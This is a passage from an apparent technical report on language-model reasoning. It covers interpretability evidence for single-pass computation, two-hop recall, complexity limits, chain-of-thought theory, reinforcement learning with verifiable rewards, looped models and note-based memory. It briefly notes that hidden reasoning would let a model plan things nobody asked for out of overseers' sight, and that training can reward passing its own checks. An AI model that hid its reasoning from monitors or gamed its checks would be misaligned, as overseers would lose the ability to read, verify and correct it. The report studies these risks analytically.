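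Patel finds this implausible. People have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he doesn't see how an automated researcher could find it without even a child's ability to learn. A builder doesn't always need the ability it builds, since AlphaZero's engineers couldn't play Go as well as their program. But the engineers could learn from failed attempts over months of work, which is the ability in dispute. A frozen model would have to get the same benefit from its notes and experimental results.

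### Where the views part

Six points separate these camps from one another and from the sceptics who see only an input-output mapping. Some entries in the table are forecasts people have made, and others are inferences from their positions, because few of them have addressed every point.

| Point | Training yields only a mapping | Nothing basic is missing | Lasting learning is missing | Successors will improve |
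|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning within one pass | Recall and shortcuts | Some, and more with scale | Some, but the main gap is elsewhere | Enough to support research |
| Intermediate steps | Imitation of human working | A large gain that training can extend | Real reasoning, but its lessons fade after the session | Enough to plan and run experiments |
| Notes as memory | No substitute for learning | Enough for much of a job, with long context | Too brittle outside text-based work | Enough to hand work to the next model |
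| Safe weight updates | People must retrain the model | Likely soon, perhaps unnecessary | Needed, and still hard | Unnecessary during use, since a new model replaces the old |
| Self-made lessons | People must supply data and rewards | Checkable tasks first, then wider skills | Hard without a reliable judge | Models prepare training for their successors |
| Pace | As fast as people retrain | Human-like job learning in one to three years (Amodei) | Human-like job learning around 2032 (Patel) | Faster once AI automates research, perhaps 2028 (*AI 2027* author) |

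Whether models can reason within a single pass matters less to these three camps than to the sceptics. Amodei and Patel both point to what models write before they answer. Their positions would still hold if single passes did little more than recall, as long as the written steps contribute to the answer.

The video editor's job would be a good test of how well notes work. A client could give a frozen model six months of edits, comments and corrections, then compare its work with that of a person who had spent the same six months on the job. A good result in programming alone would be weak evidence, because both men expect notes to work best there.

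The disagreement about self-made lessons may be narrower than it looks. Patel can imagine a model that turns a client's feedback into practice problems and trains on them, but he thinks this would be very hard across many kinds of work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied under the June essay that people also learn by noticing what went well and adjusting. He thinks AI systems judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially once training rewards them for passing their own checks, and learn less from each attempt. He considers both differences a matter of degree and thinks they are shrinking.

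Greenblatt nonetheless expects radical change around 2032, as Patel does. He thinks companies will fully automate AI research before any model learns as efficiently as the best people, because they can make up for inefficient learning with far more data and computation. This would suit the successor route, but an automated researcher would still need a reliable judge, because if it can't tell which of its experiments worked, it will pass its mistakes on to the next model.

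## Whether a single pass through the network reasons or only recalls

Researchers test whether a network calculates its answers or only recalls them by recording its activations during a forward pass, changing some of them, and checking whether the output changes as it would if the network were calculating.

People often conflate three claims about a single pass through the network: that it can contain several steps of computation, that it can carry them out reliably, and that it can handle problems of any length. One well-tested example is enough to establish the first claim, even if the same model often fails elsewhere. A proof that no pass can solve arbitrarily long problems wouldn't show that a pass can't solve short ones.

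### A network that adds by rotating

The clearest known example of a neural network calculating an answer comes from a very small network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add whole numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, and subtracting a full turn of 113 leaves 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network trained on about 30% of them and at first only memorised those. Much later in training, it began to get the other pairs right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

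By then the network had learned a method based on trigonometry, which nobody had given it:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. For the number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how many times the position goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to 113.
2. It multiplies these values to get the position of the sum, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine. A full turn ends where it began, so 150 and 37 have the same position.
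3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, and all the others score less.

One circle would separate the answers badly. With k = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With k = 52, the same answer scores −0.97, but an answer off by 50 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from about five values of k, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. The network failed when Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies from its output, but performance didn't suffer when they removed the others.

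This counts as reasoning in this report's sense because the network uses an intermediate result, the position of the sum, to reach its answer. But the network was trained on only one task, with nearly a third of all possible problems. The result shows that ordinary training can produce a network that calculates, but not whether language models do the same.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts of several open language models, including versions of Llama 3, that produce the answers to short arithmetic problems. They found many units that each respond to some numerical pattern and raise the probability of the answers that fit it. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and it is neither a general procedure nor a table of stored answers.

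When a model computes 226 − 68, one unit might respond to the rough size of the two numbers and favour every answer from 150 to 180. Another might respond to the final digits, 6 and 8, and favour answers ending in 8. Together they leave 158, 168 and 178. A third unit that favours numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would leave only 158. No single unit does the subtraction, and the model gets the right answer if enough of these rules favour it.

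This partly supports Chollet's suspicion that networks rely on shortcuts, because a set of narrow rules has to grow as the numbers get longer. But the model does more than recall, since it works out two partial results from the question, the rough size and the last digit. Because the rules mostly work in parallel, this kind of arithmetic provides little evidence about whether a pass can use the result of one step in the next.

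### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A question that needs two facts in a fixed order is a better test. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered one. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model had to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, without writing "Texas". The researchers broke its activations down into features, patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

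Without the replacement, the active Texas features would be weak evidence of two-step reasoning. A model that had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin might also activate Texas features, because the three words often occur together. But then replacing those features with California ones would not have changed the answer. The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut and a two-step route at the same time.

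The same project tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhymes in advance. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which repeats the test on open models, describes the original result. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features at the line break and added one for "green", the ending changed. The same intervention elsewhere in the prompt had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line 70% of the time with a word the researchers had injected.

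However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Either their tools missed some of these features, or the model doesn't always plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found much less planning in the models it examined. These models begin the second line with little sign of a chosen rhyme. As the line nears its end, features that mark this position become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model gets the sound it has to match. A model can therefore write good couplets without planning them, and only an intervention can show whether it planned.

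### Unspoken words in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied similar tests to newer models. Their paper, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the activations would affect what the model writes, at that point or later, averaged over a thousand pieces of text. In symbols,

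J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t, h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying a set of activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. These are words the model is disposed to write at some point, even if it isn't about to write any of them.

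One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 similar prompts, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

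Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, so the model was using the animal before it had worked out the number of legs. If swapping the animals had changed the answer only because the "spider" component contained a little of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The team also looked at rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" at every position in the text made the model write "morning light" instead of "coming fight". This is good evidence of planning because the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

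For longer chains, the best example is (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Opus 4.5 answers correctly without writing any steps. In the lens, 21 reaches the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers. The model takes these three steps in the right order within one pass, and further interventions confirmed that it uses the numbers at those depths. This is still compatible with the bag of heuristics, because narrow rules could produce 21 and then 42.

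Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest of these word components at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version of the test, accuracy on two-fact questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model still wrote fluently, classified the mood of a text and answered multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before, but it did much worse at analogies, simple ciphers and translation. It could also pick the odd one out of a list almost as well as before, so Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is too broad. The test supports the narrower claim that these models rely on unspoken intermediate words for some kinds of inference and hardly at all for others.

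The failed swaps are harder to interpret. Even the larger models did not give the predicted answer in three prompts out of ten. The models may have used a shortcut, or the lens may have missed part of the intermediate result, because it can only find concepts that correspond to a single token.

### Two facts that a model can recall but not combine

To measure reliability, a test has to rule out shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" because its training data often mention her and the country together, or because the United States is a good guess for many questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have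 appeared together in training.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts that no model could have seen before. For example, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question that combined the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to answer this kind of question. For another 243 pairs, the models saw only the separate facts. They recalled these facts individually and could usually combine them if they wrote out the middle step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

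Two attempts to fix this in Llama 3 8B failed. In one, the researchers trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the upper layers, so that a pass would reach them in the right order. In the other, they rewarded the model for representing the middle name internally.

The same model did better than chance when the two facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. It also had some success when only one fact was invented. For example, after learning that a made-up person's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the real-world facts involved, so it succeeded in about three in ten cases where it could have. No document could have linked the invented people to those answers, so Balesni and colleagues are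 right to treat this as proof that a model can combine two facts in one pass, although the success rate is poor for such a simple task.

Newer open models still often fail to combine remembered facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen of them with written reasoning turned off, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. One question, the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, requires two facts, and the longest chains require six. The memory tests used only chains in which the model could answer every step when asked separately. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined two remembered facts 37–64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time.

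The same three models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. With invented names and sixteen irrelevant chains mixed in, they combined two facts every time and three at least 94% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly beyond that, and at six facts Kimi got 29% right while the other two did no better than guessing. The researchers also gave the models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points. All three could name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Finding such a point is harder than following a chain because the model also has to rule out direct neighbours.

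Since models handle facts in the prompt so much better, the main difficulty seems to be retrieving the second fact from the weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a likely reason in an eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts. When the network recalls a single fact, the lower layers have usually found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers learn only to convert it into an output. A two-step question requires the upper layers to look up another fact. They can do this only for facts that served as the second step in training examples, even though the network can recall the other facts on their own.

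*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for biographies of invented people. Small models trained only on single facts recalled nearly all of them. When the training text also combined facts about some of the people, the models could answer up to about three quarters of new two-step questions about that group. They answered only about 1–2% of such questions about people whose facts had appeared only separately, and none of nine ways of adding combined text about the first group improved this. The largest model had 774 million weights, so the result may not hold for current systems, whose training data combine facts in far more ways.

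Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so both lookups went through the same layers. The network could then answer every kind of two-step question it had failed before. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that reusing layers was not enough when a network had to predict every token, as language models do. An ordinary transformer and two existing designs with loops answered almost no questions whose middle step was missing from the two-step training examples. They built three new versions that pass the middle answer to the second loop as if it were a written token. Two were almost perfect when trained only to predict the answer, but when Zhang and Chen trained the design to predict every token, its accuracy rose and then fell.

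Scale and more training also make a difference, at least for facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and said that three others were born in the same years, and the question required linking the two. The transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Some of the models that Detkov and colleagues tested are hundreds of times larger, and on a similar task the three main ones made no mistakes.

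### Why five cups are harder than four

A network that made no mistakes on short chains would still face a limit on length. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can, in a single pass, solve only problems in a class called TC0. The proof assumes that the number of digits in each internal value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, so it covers real models, which use a fixed number of digits.

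TC0 is defined by circuits of simple gates. Each gate takes any number of zeros and ones and outputs a single zero or one. The allowed gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A problem belongs to TC0 if there is a circuit for every input length n, the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and the number of layers does not grow with n. Circuits for longer inputs can therefore be wider but not deeper, much as a transformer handles a longer text by processing more positions in parallel through the same number of layers.

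Many useful problems are in TC0, including adding, multiplying and sorting numbers. A problem that probably isn't involves five cups in a row, A B C D E, and a list of swaps:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Positions 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| Positions 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

The task is to give the cups' final order after a list of swaps of any length. A network can't just count how often each swap occurs, because the order of the swaps matters. Doing the first two swaps in the opposite order would produce C A B D E instead of B C A D E.

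Working through the list one swap at a time takes as many steps as there are swaps. Working in pairs is quicker. The first two swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, and so do the next two. A network could work out all these pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every combination of two rearrangements. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, but slowly. A thousand swaps need ten rounds and a million need twenty.

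In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in a class called NC1, whose circuits can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input's length. Most specialists believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through lists of every length in one pass. Five is the smallest number for which this holds, because TC0 circuits can track four.

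The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem. Balesni and colleagues doubt that it does much to restrict models with more than a hundred layers. In the cups example, twenty rounds of pairing can handle a million swaps, which is more than most contexts can hold. Those rounds would in theory fit into the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B, though it is unclear whether training would ever find the pairing method. One step of the arithmetic problem in Opus 4.5 took up about 8% of the network's depth, and at that rate a whole pass would have room for only about twelve steps in a row. The theorem also can't explain why models fail to combine two facts, since that takes only two lookups.

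The limit also applies only to a single pass. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap only has to work out one swap before writing the next line.

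## What written or hidden intermediate steps add

Writing down the order of the cups helps because each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it have computed, for the current token and for earlier ones. No other layer can use a result that first appears in the top layer. If the model writes the result down, the written token enters the next forward pass at the bottom, where every layer can use it. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 80,000 layers of computation in a row instead of 80.

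Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. The text serves the same purpose as the tape in the counting machine described earlier. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. Like the rest of the context, the text normally lasts for only one session.

### What the theorems prove

After proving the limit on single passes, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how far written steps lift it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that the answer depends on how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input:

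| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and probably not whether a route connects two points on a map of one-way streets |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including tracking the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

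The general result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²),

ignoring logarithmic factors on the right. CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing about t(n) tokens. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, a fixed rule working on a tape, can solve in about t(n) steps.

To prove the left half, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that imitates any Turing machine, writing one token per step. Each token records only what changed. When the counting machine goes from 3 to 4, for example, the tokens would mean "wrote 0, moved left", "wrote 0, moved left" and "wrote 1, stopped". To read the current square of the tape, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, then uses attention to find the last token that records a write there. The right half holds because an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer's n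 + t(n) passes, each of which compares its token with at most n + t(n) others.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for networks whose internal values have a fixed number of digits, as in real models. Without written steps, these networks can solve only problems in AC0, which is a smaller class than TC0 because its circuits have no majority gates. With T steps, they can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, provided the network gets slightly wider as inputs get longer. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining rearrangements of five items. The transformers needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but without those steps they needed many layers or failed.

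Both theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal warn that theirs doesn't show that training would find them. Their construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. A fixed power of n can also be very large. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n³ is a billion, which is a thousand times the longest context in most current products.

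The theorems also assume that the network makes no mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never checks its work will complete 100 steps correctly 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. So the value of intermediate steps depends heavily on how well training teaches a model to use them.

### Training on attempts that a program can check

Language models write out steps partly because people do so in the texts they learn from. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 get much better at it through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training repeats the same loop many times:

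1. The software picks a problem with an answer that a program can check.
2. The model makes several attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
3. The checking program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training algorithm makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to the next problems.

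The dominant algorithm, according to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It judges each attempt against the others on the same problem, using

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at 17 × 24:

| Attempt | Final answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 408 | 1 | +1 |
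| B | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 418 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 408 | 1 | +1 |

The average score is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO then changes the weights so that every token in A and D becomes more likely and every token in B and C less likely. To keep each update small, it usually maximises a capped quantity,

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage),

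where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds ρ within the range shown. With ε = 0.2, a token in attempt A that started at a probability of 0.30 brings no further gain once it passes 0.36.

If only attempt A had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others would have had −0.58 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. But if all four attempts fail, every score equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

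The checking program scores only the final answer, so if attempt D reached 408 by luck because two errors cancelled out, its faulty steps would get the same +1. This looks like the sceptics' premise that training scores only outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that the training promotes correct reasoning anyway. That is plausible when answers are hard to guess, because sound steps will reach the right answer more often than unsound ones.

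### More ability or more reliability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve any problem that its base model, the version before this training, could not. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

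For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Training raised pass@1 from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on six competition problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound chain of thought for five of them.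 By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

The training is still useful despite these results. Someone with a reliable checker can pick the one correct answer out of 256, but most users can't, so a higher pass@1 matters more to them. For self-improvement, however, whether training adds new abilities matters more, because a system that only becomes more consistent will eventually stop improving.

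*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest counterexample. The researchers turned an old Flash game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. Ordinary GRPO also failed, as expected from the arithmetic above. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed until the model occasionally solved a whole puzzle, and went back to scoring 1 or 0. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model learned to solve puzzles it could not solve before, although people had to design the partial credit that got it started.

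Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied when this happens. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range. When they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42% on problems longer than any in the original training. Reinforcement learning could also build on examples from a new setting if they made up 1% of the original training, but 0.1% was not enough.

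Two papers from 2026 suggest that training can add some abilities while removing others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute such losses to forgetting. They found that training on hard problems most expands the range of problems a model can solve, but that long training on them makes it worse at easy ones. In mathematics, where base models already do well, this forgetting can hide the gain.

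Most released models seem to have gained little new ability this way. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty of them with their starting versions, which could already write long chains of thought. Under a tight token limit, most of the change came from finishing in time. Under a generous one, the trained models were right more often on problems that both versions could finish. Solving problems that the starting version had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions.

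In an experiment with physics problems, training helped far more when the model could already solve a problem some of the time. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights learned all 10 of the physical mechanisms it had solved more than 10% of the time before training, but only 6 of the 32 it had solved less than 0.5% of the time. It then practiced eight of the mechanisms it had failed to learn intensively for another 200 steps, and still learned none of them. At a success rate of 0.5%, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 4% of the time, so GRPO rarely has a successful attempt to reinforce.

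*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar dependence for combining skills. A model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned to solve three- to five-part problems through reinforcement learning, while a model that knew only the individual parts did not improve. Tool use looks more promising. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained model's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

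Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, claims to settle the dispute with a theorem that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve. The theorem assumes that the model has a fixed set of strategies, that training only changes how often it uses each one, and that each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems. Under those assumptions, using one strategy more often must make some problem harder to solve. But they also rule out the model finding a new strategy, which seems to have happened with the sorting puzzles.

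Reliability and ability are harder to separate than either side suggests. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 38,000 attempts, so even pass@256 will be close to zero. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but training made a practically unsolvable problem solvable in a few attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain how better execution of existing skills can lead to new abilities.

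The best reading of the evidence so far is probably that training makes a model more reliable at problems it already solves occasionally, and lets it solve problems that were just beyond its ability. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest repeating the process with harder problems as the model improves. That could improve a model a great deal, as long as someone or something keeps supplying problems of the right difficulty and a way to check the answers.

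### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, June 2025) tested how well written reasoning holds up as problems get longer. It used puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. It compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without a long chain of thought, for example DeepSeek's R1 with V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, and the paper concluded that reasoning models face the same basic limits and only reach them later.

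*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the scoring did not distinguish reasoning from the ability to produce a very long answer. It also argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767, but the rule for choosing each move never changes. A short program that prints the moves would demonstrate the same method.

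A model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish the 10-disk puzzle in 36% of attempts and the 15-disk puzzle practically never. We should therefore expect a solver with a small, steady error rate to drop to zero, so the drop can't show that the solver doesn't understand the method. Apple's result still matters for long tasks, because a system that works alone for days has to notice and correct its mistakes.

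Results from late 2026 rule out the broader claim that written reasoning breaks down on hard problems. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* That gain also reflects larger models and better training, so it doesn't measure what the written steps contributed.

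How a model's working memory is handled may greatly affect its performance on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the context.

### Reasoning in hidden states

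A model can also take extra steps without writing them down. A looped, or recurrent-depth, model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Running eight layers ten times gives the depth of 80 layers with the weights of eight. Another approach, continuous thought, feeds the model's last internal values back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. If those values are 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, they can hold about 65,000 bits, compared with about 17 for a written token, though the model may not use all of that capacity.

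Loops are powerful in theory. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds, and that they can do more when the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In the cups example, each loop could do one round of pairing, so 20 loops would be enough for a million swaps. A model that wrote down the order after every swap would need a million lines.

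Trained models fall well short of this. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that looped models have brought gains in language modelling and reasoning, and that very small ones have done well on hard puzzles when training data are scarce. But it describes models that reason in hidden states as fragile and difficult to train, and cites a case in which training a looped model took as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size.

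It is still unclear what the loops do. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that in many models each layer settles into a fixed pattern, and that each loop tends to repeat the stages an ordinary network goes through once. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tracked eight models loop by loop. Most had largely settled on the next token after one or two loops, although one, Huginn, settled gradually. Harder problems did not change the pattern, even though the main attraction of loops is that a model could use more of them when a problem requires it. This is more telling than the early settling, which would be unsurprising on its own because most words in a text are easy to predict.

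Hidden steps also make a system harder to oversee. A person can read a chain of thought and find the line where a calculation went wrong, or notice that the model is planning something nobody asked for. This record is incomplete, because models also compute things they never write down. With hidden steps, though, people have only the answer and long lists of numbers, and tools like the Jacobian lens can translate only some of those numbers into words. If hidden reasoning comes to work much better than written reasoning, developers will have to choose between better performance and reasoning they can read.

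Hidden steps are no more permanent than written ones and are less useful to save. A harness can store a written step as plain text that people and other models can read, but saved internal values are generally usable only by the network that produced them.

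## Whether context and notes can stand in for learning

A frozen model can carry information from one task to the next if its harness saves text and loads it later. Such a system might get better at its work, as a person does with practice, or it might only have more to look up. In 2026 several groups tested this by giving models a series of related tasks and checking whether earlier tasks helped with later ones.

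### Ways to give a frozen model a memory

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) compared the main methods in use. In the simplest, the harness leaves every earlier task, action and result in the context. This avoids losing details in a summary, but the context fills up.

Compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary, delays the problem. But anything the summary leaves out is gone, as Patel found when Claude Code undid his optimisation.

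Retrieval keeps memories outside the context and loads only a few at a time. Typically, software turns each saved memory into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the new task the same way and loads the memories whose lists are closest to the task's. Asawa and colleagues tested a retrieval tool called Mem0, which extracts memories at every step, and set it to load the ten most relevant.

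The model can also write its own lessons. In the simplest version, it updates a notepad at every turn and rereads it at the start of the next. A system called ACE revises a longer playbook after each task. A harness may also store skills, which are instructions for a procedure or programs that the model can run. All of these depend on the model's judgement about what will be useful later.

### One lesson, from failure to reuse

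In one task in *Continual Learning Bench*, the model answers 40 questions about a deliberately confusing database of Amazon product reviews by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The tables have uninformative names, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes the format of some columns.

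Suppose a model with a notepad works through it:

1. A question asks for the average price of some headphones. The query returns 2,499, and the model answers $2,499.
2. The test marks the answer wrong. The model looks at a few rows and realises that the price is $24.99.
3. It writes in its notes: "Electronics prices are in cents. Divide by 100."
4. Ten questions later, it needs the price of a camera. The harness loads the note, and the first query is correct.

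The weights are the same at the end as at the beginning, but the system has stopped making a mistake.

The same note can also cause mistakes. If the migration converts electronics prices to dollars, the note will be out of date, and the model will report a $24.99 pair of headphones as costing 25 cents. Retrieval can also pick the wrong note. A question about book prices looks a lot like a note about electronics prices, so the software may load that note and lead the model to divide a price that was already in dollars.

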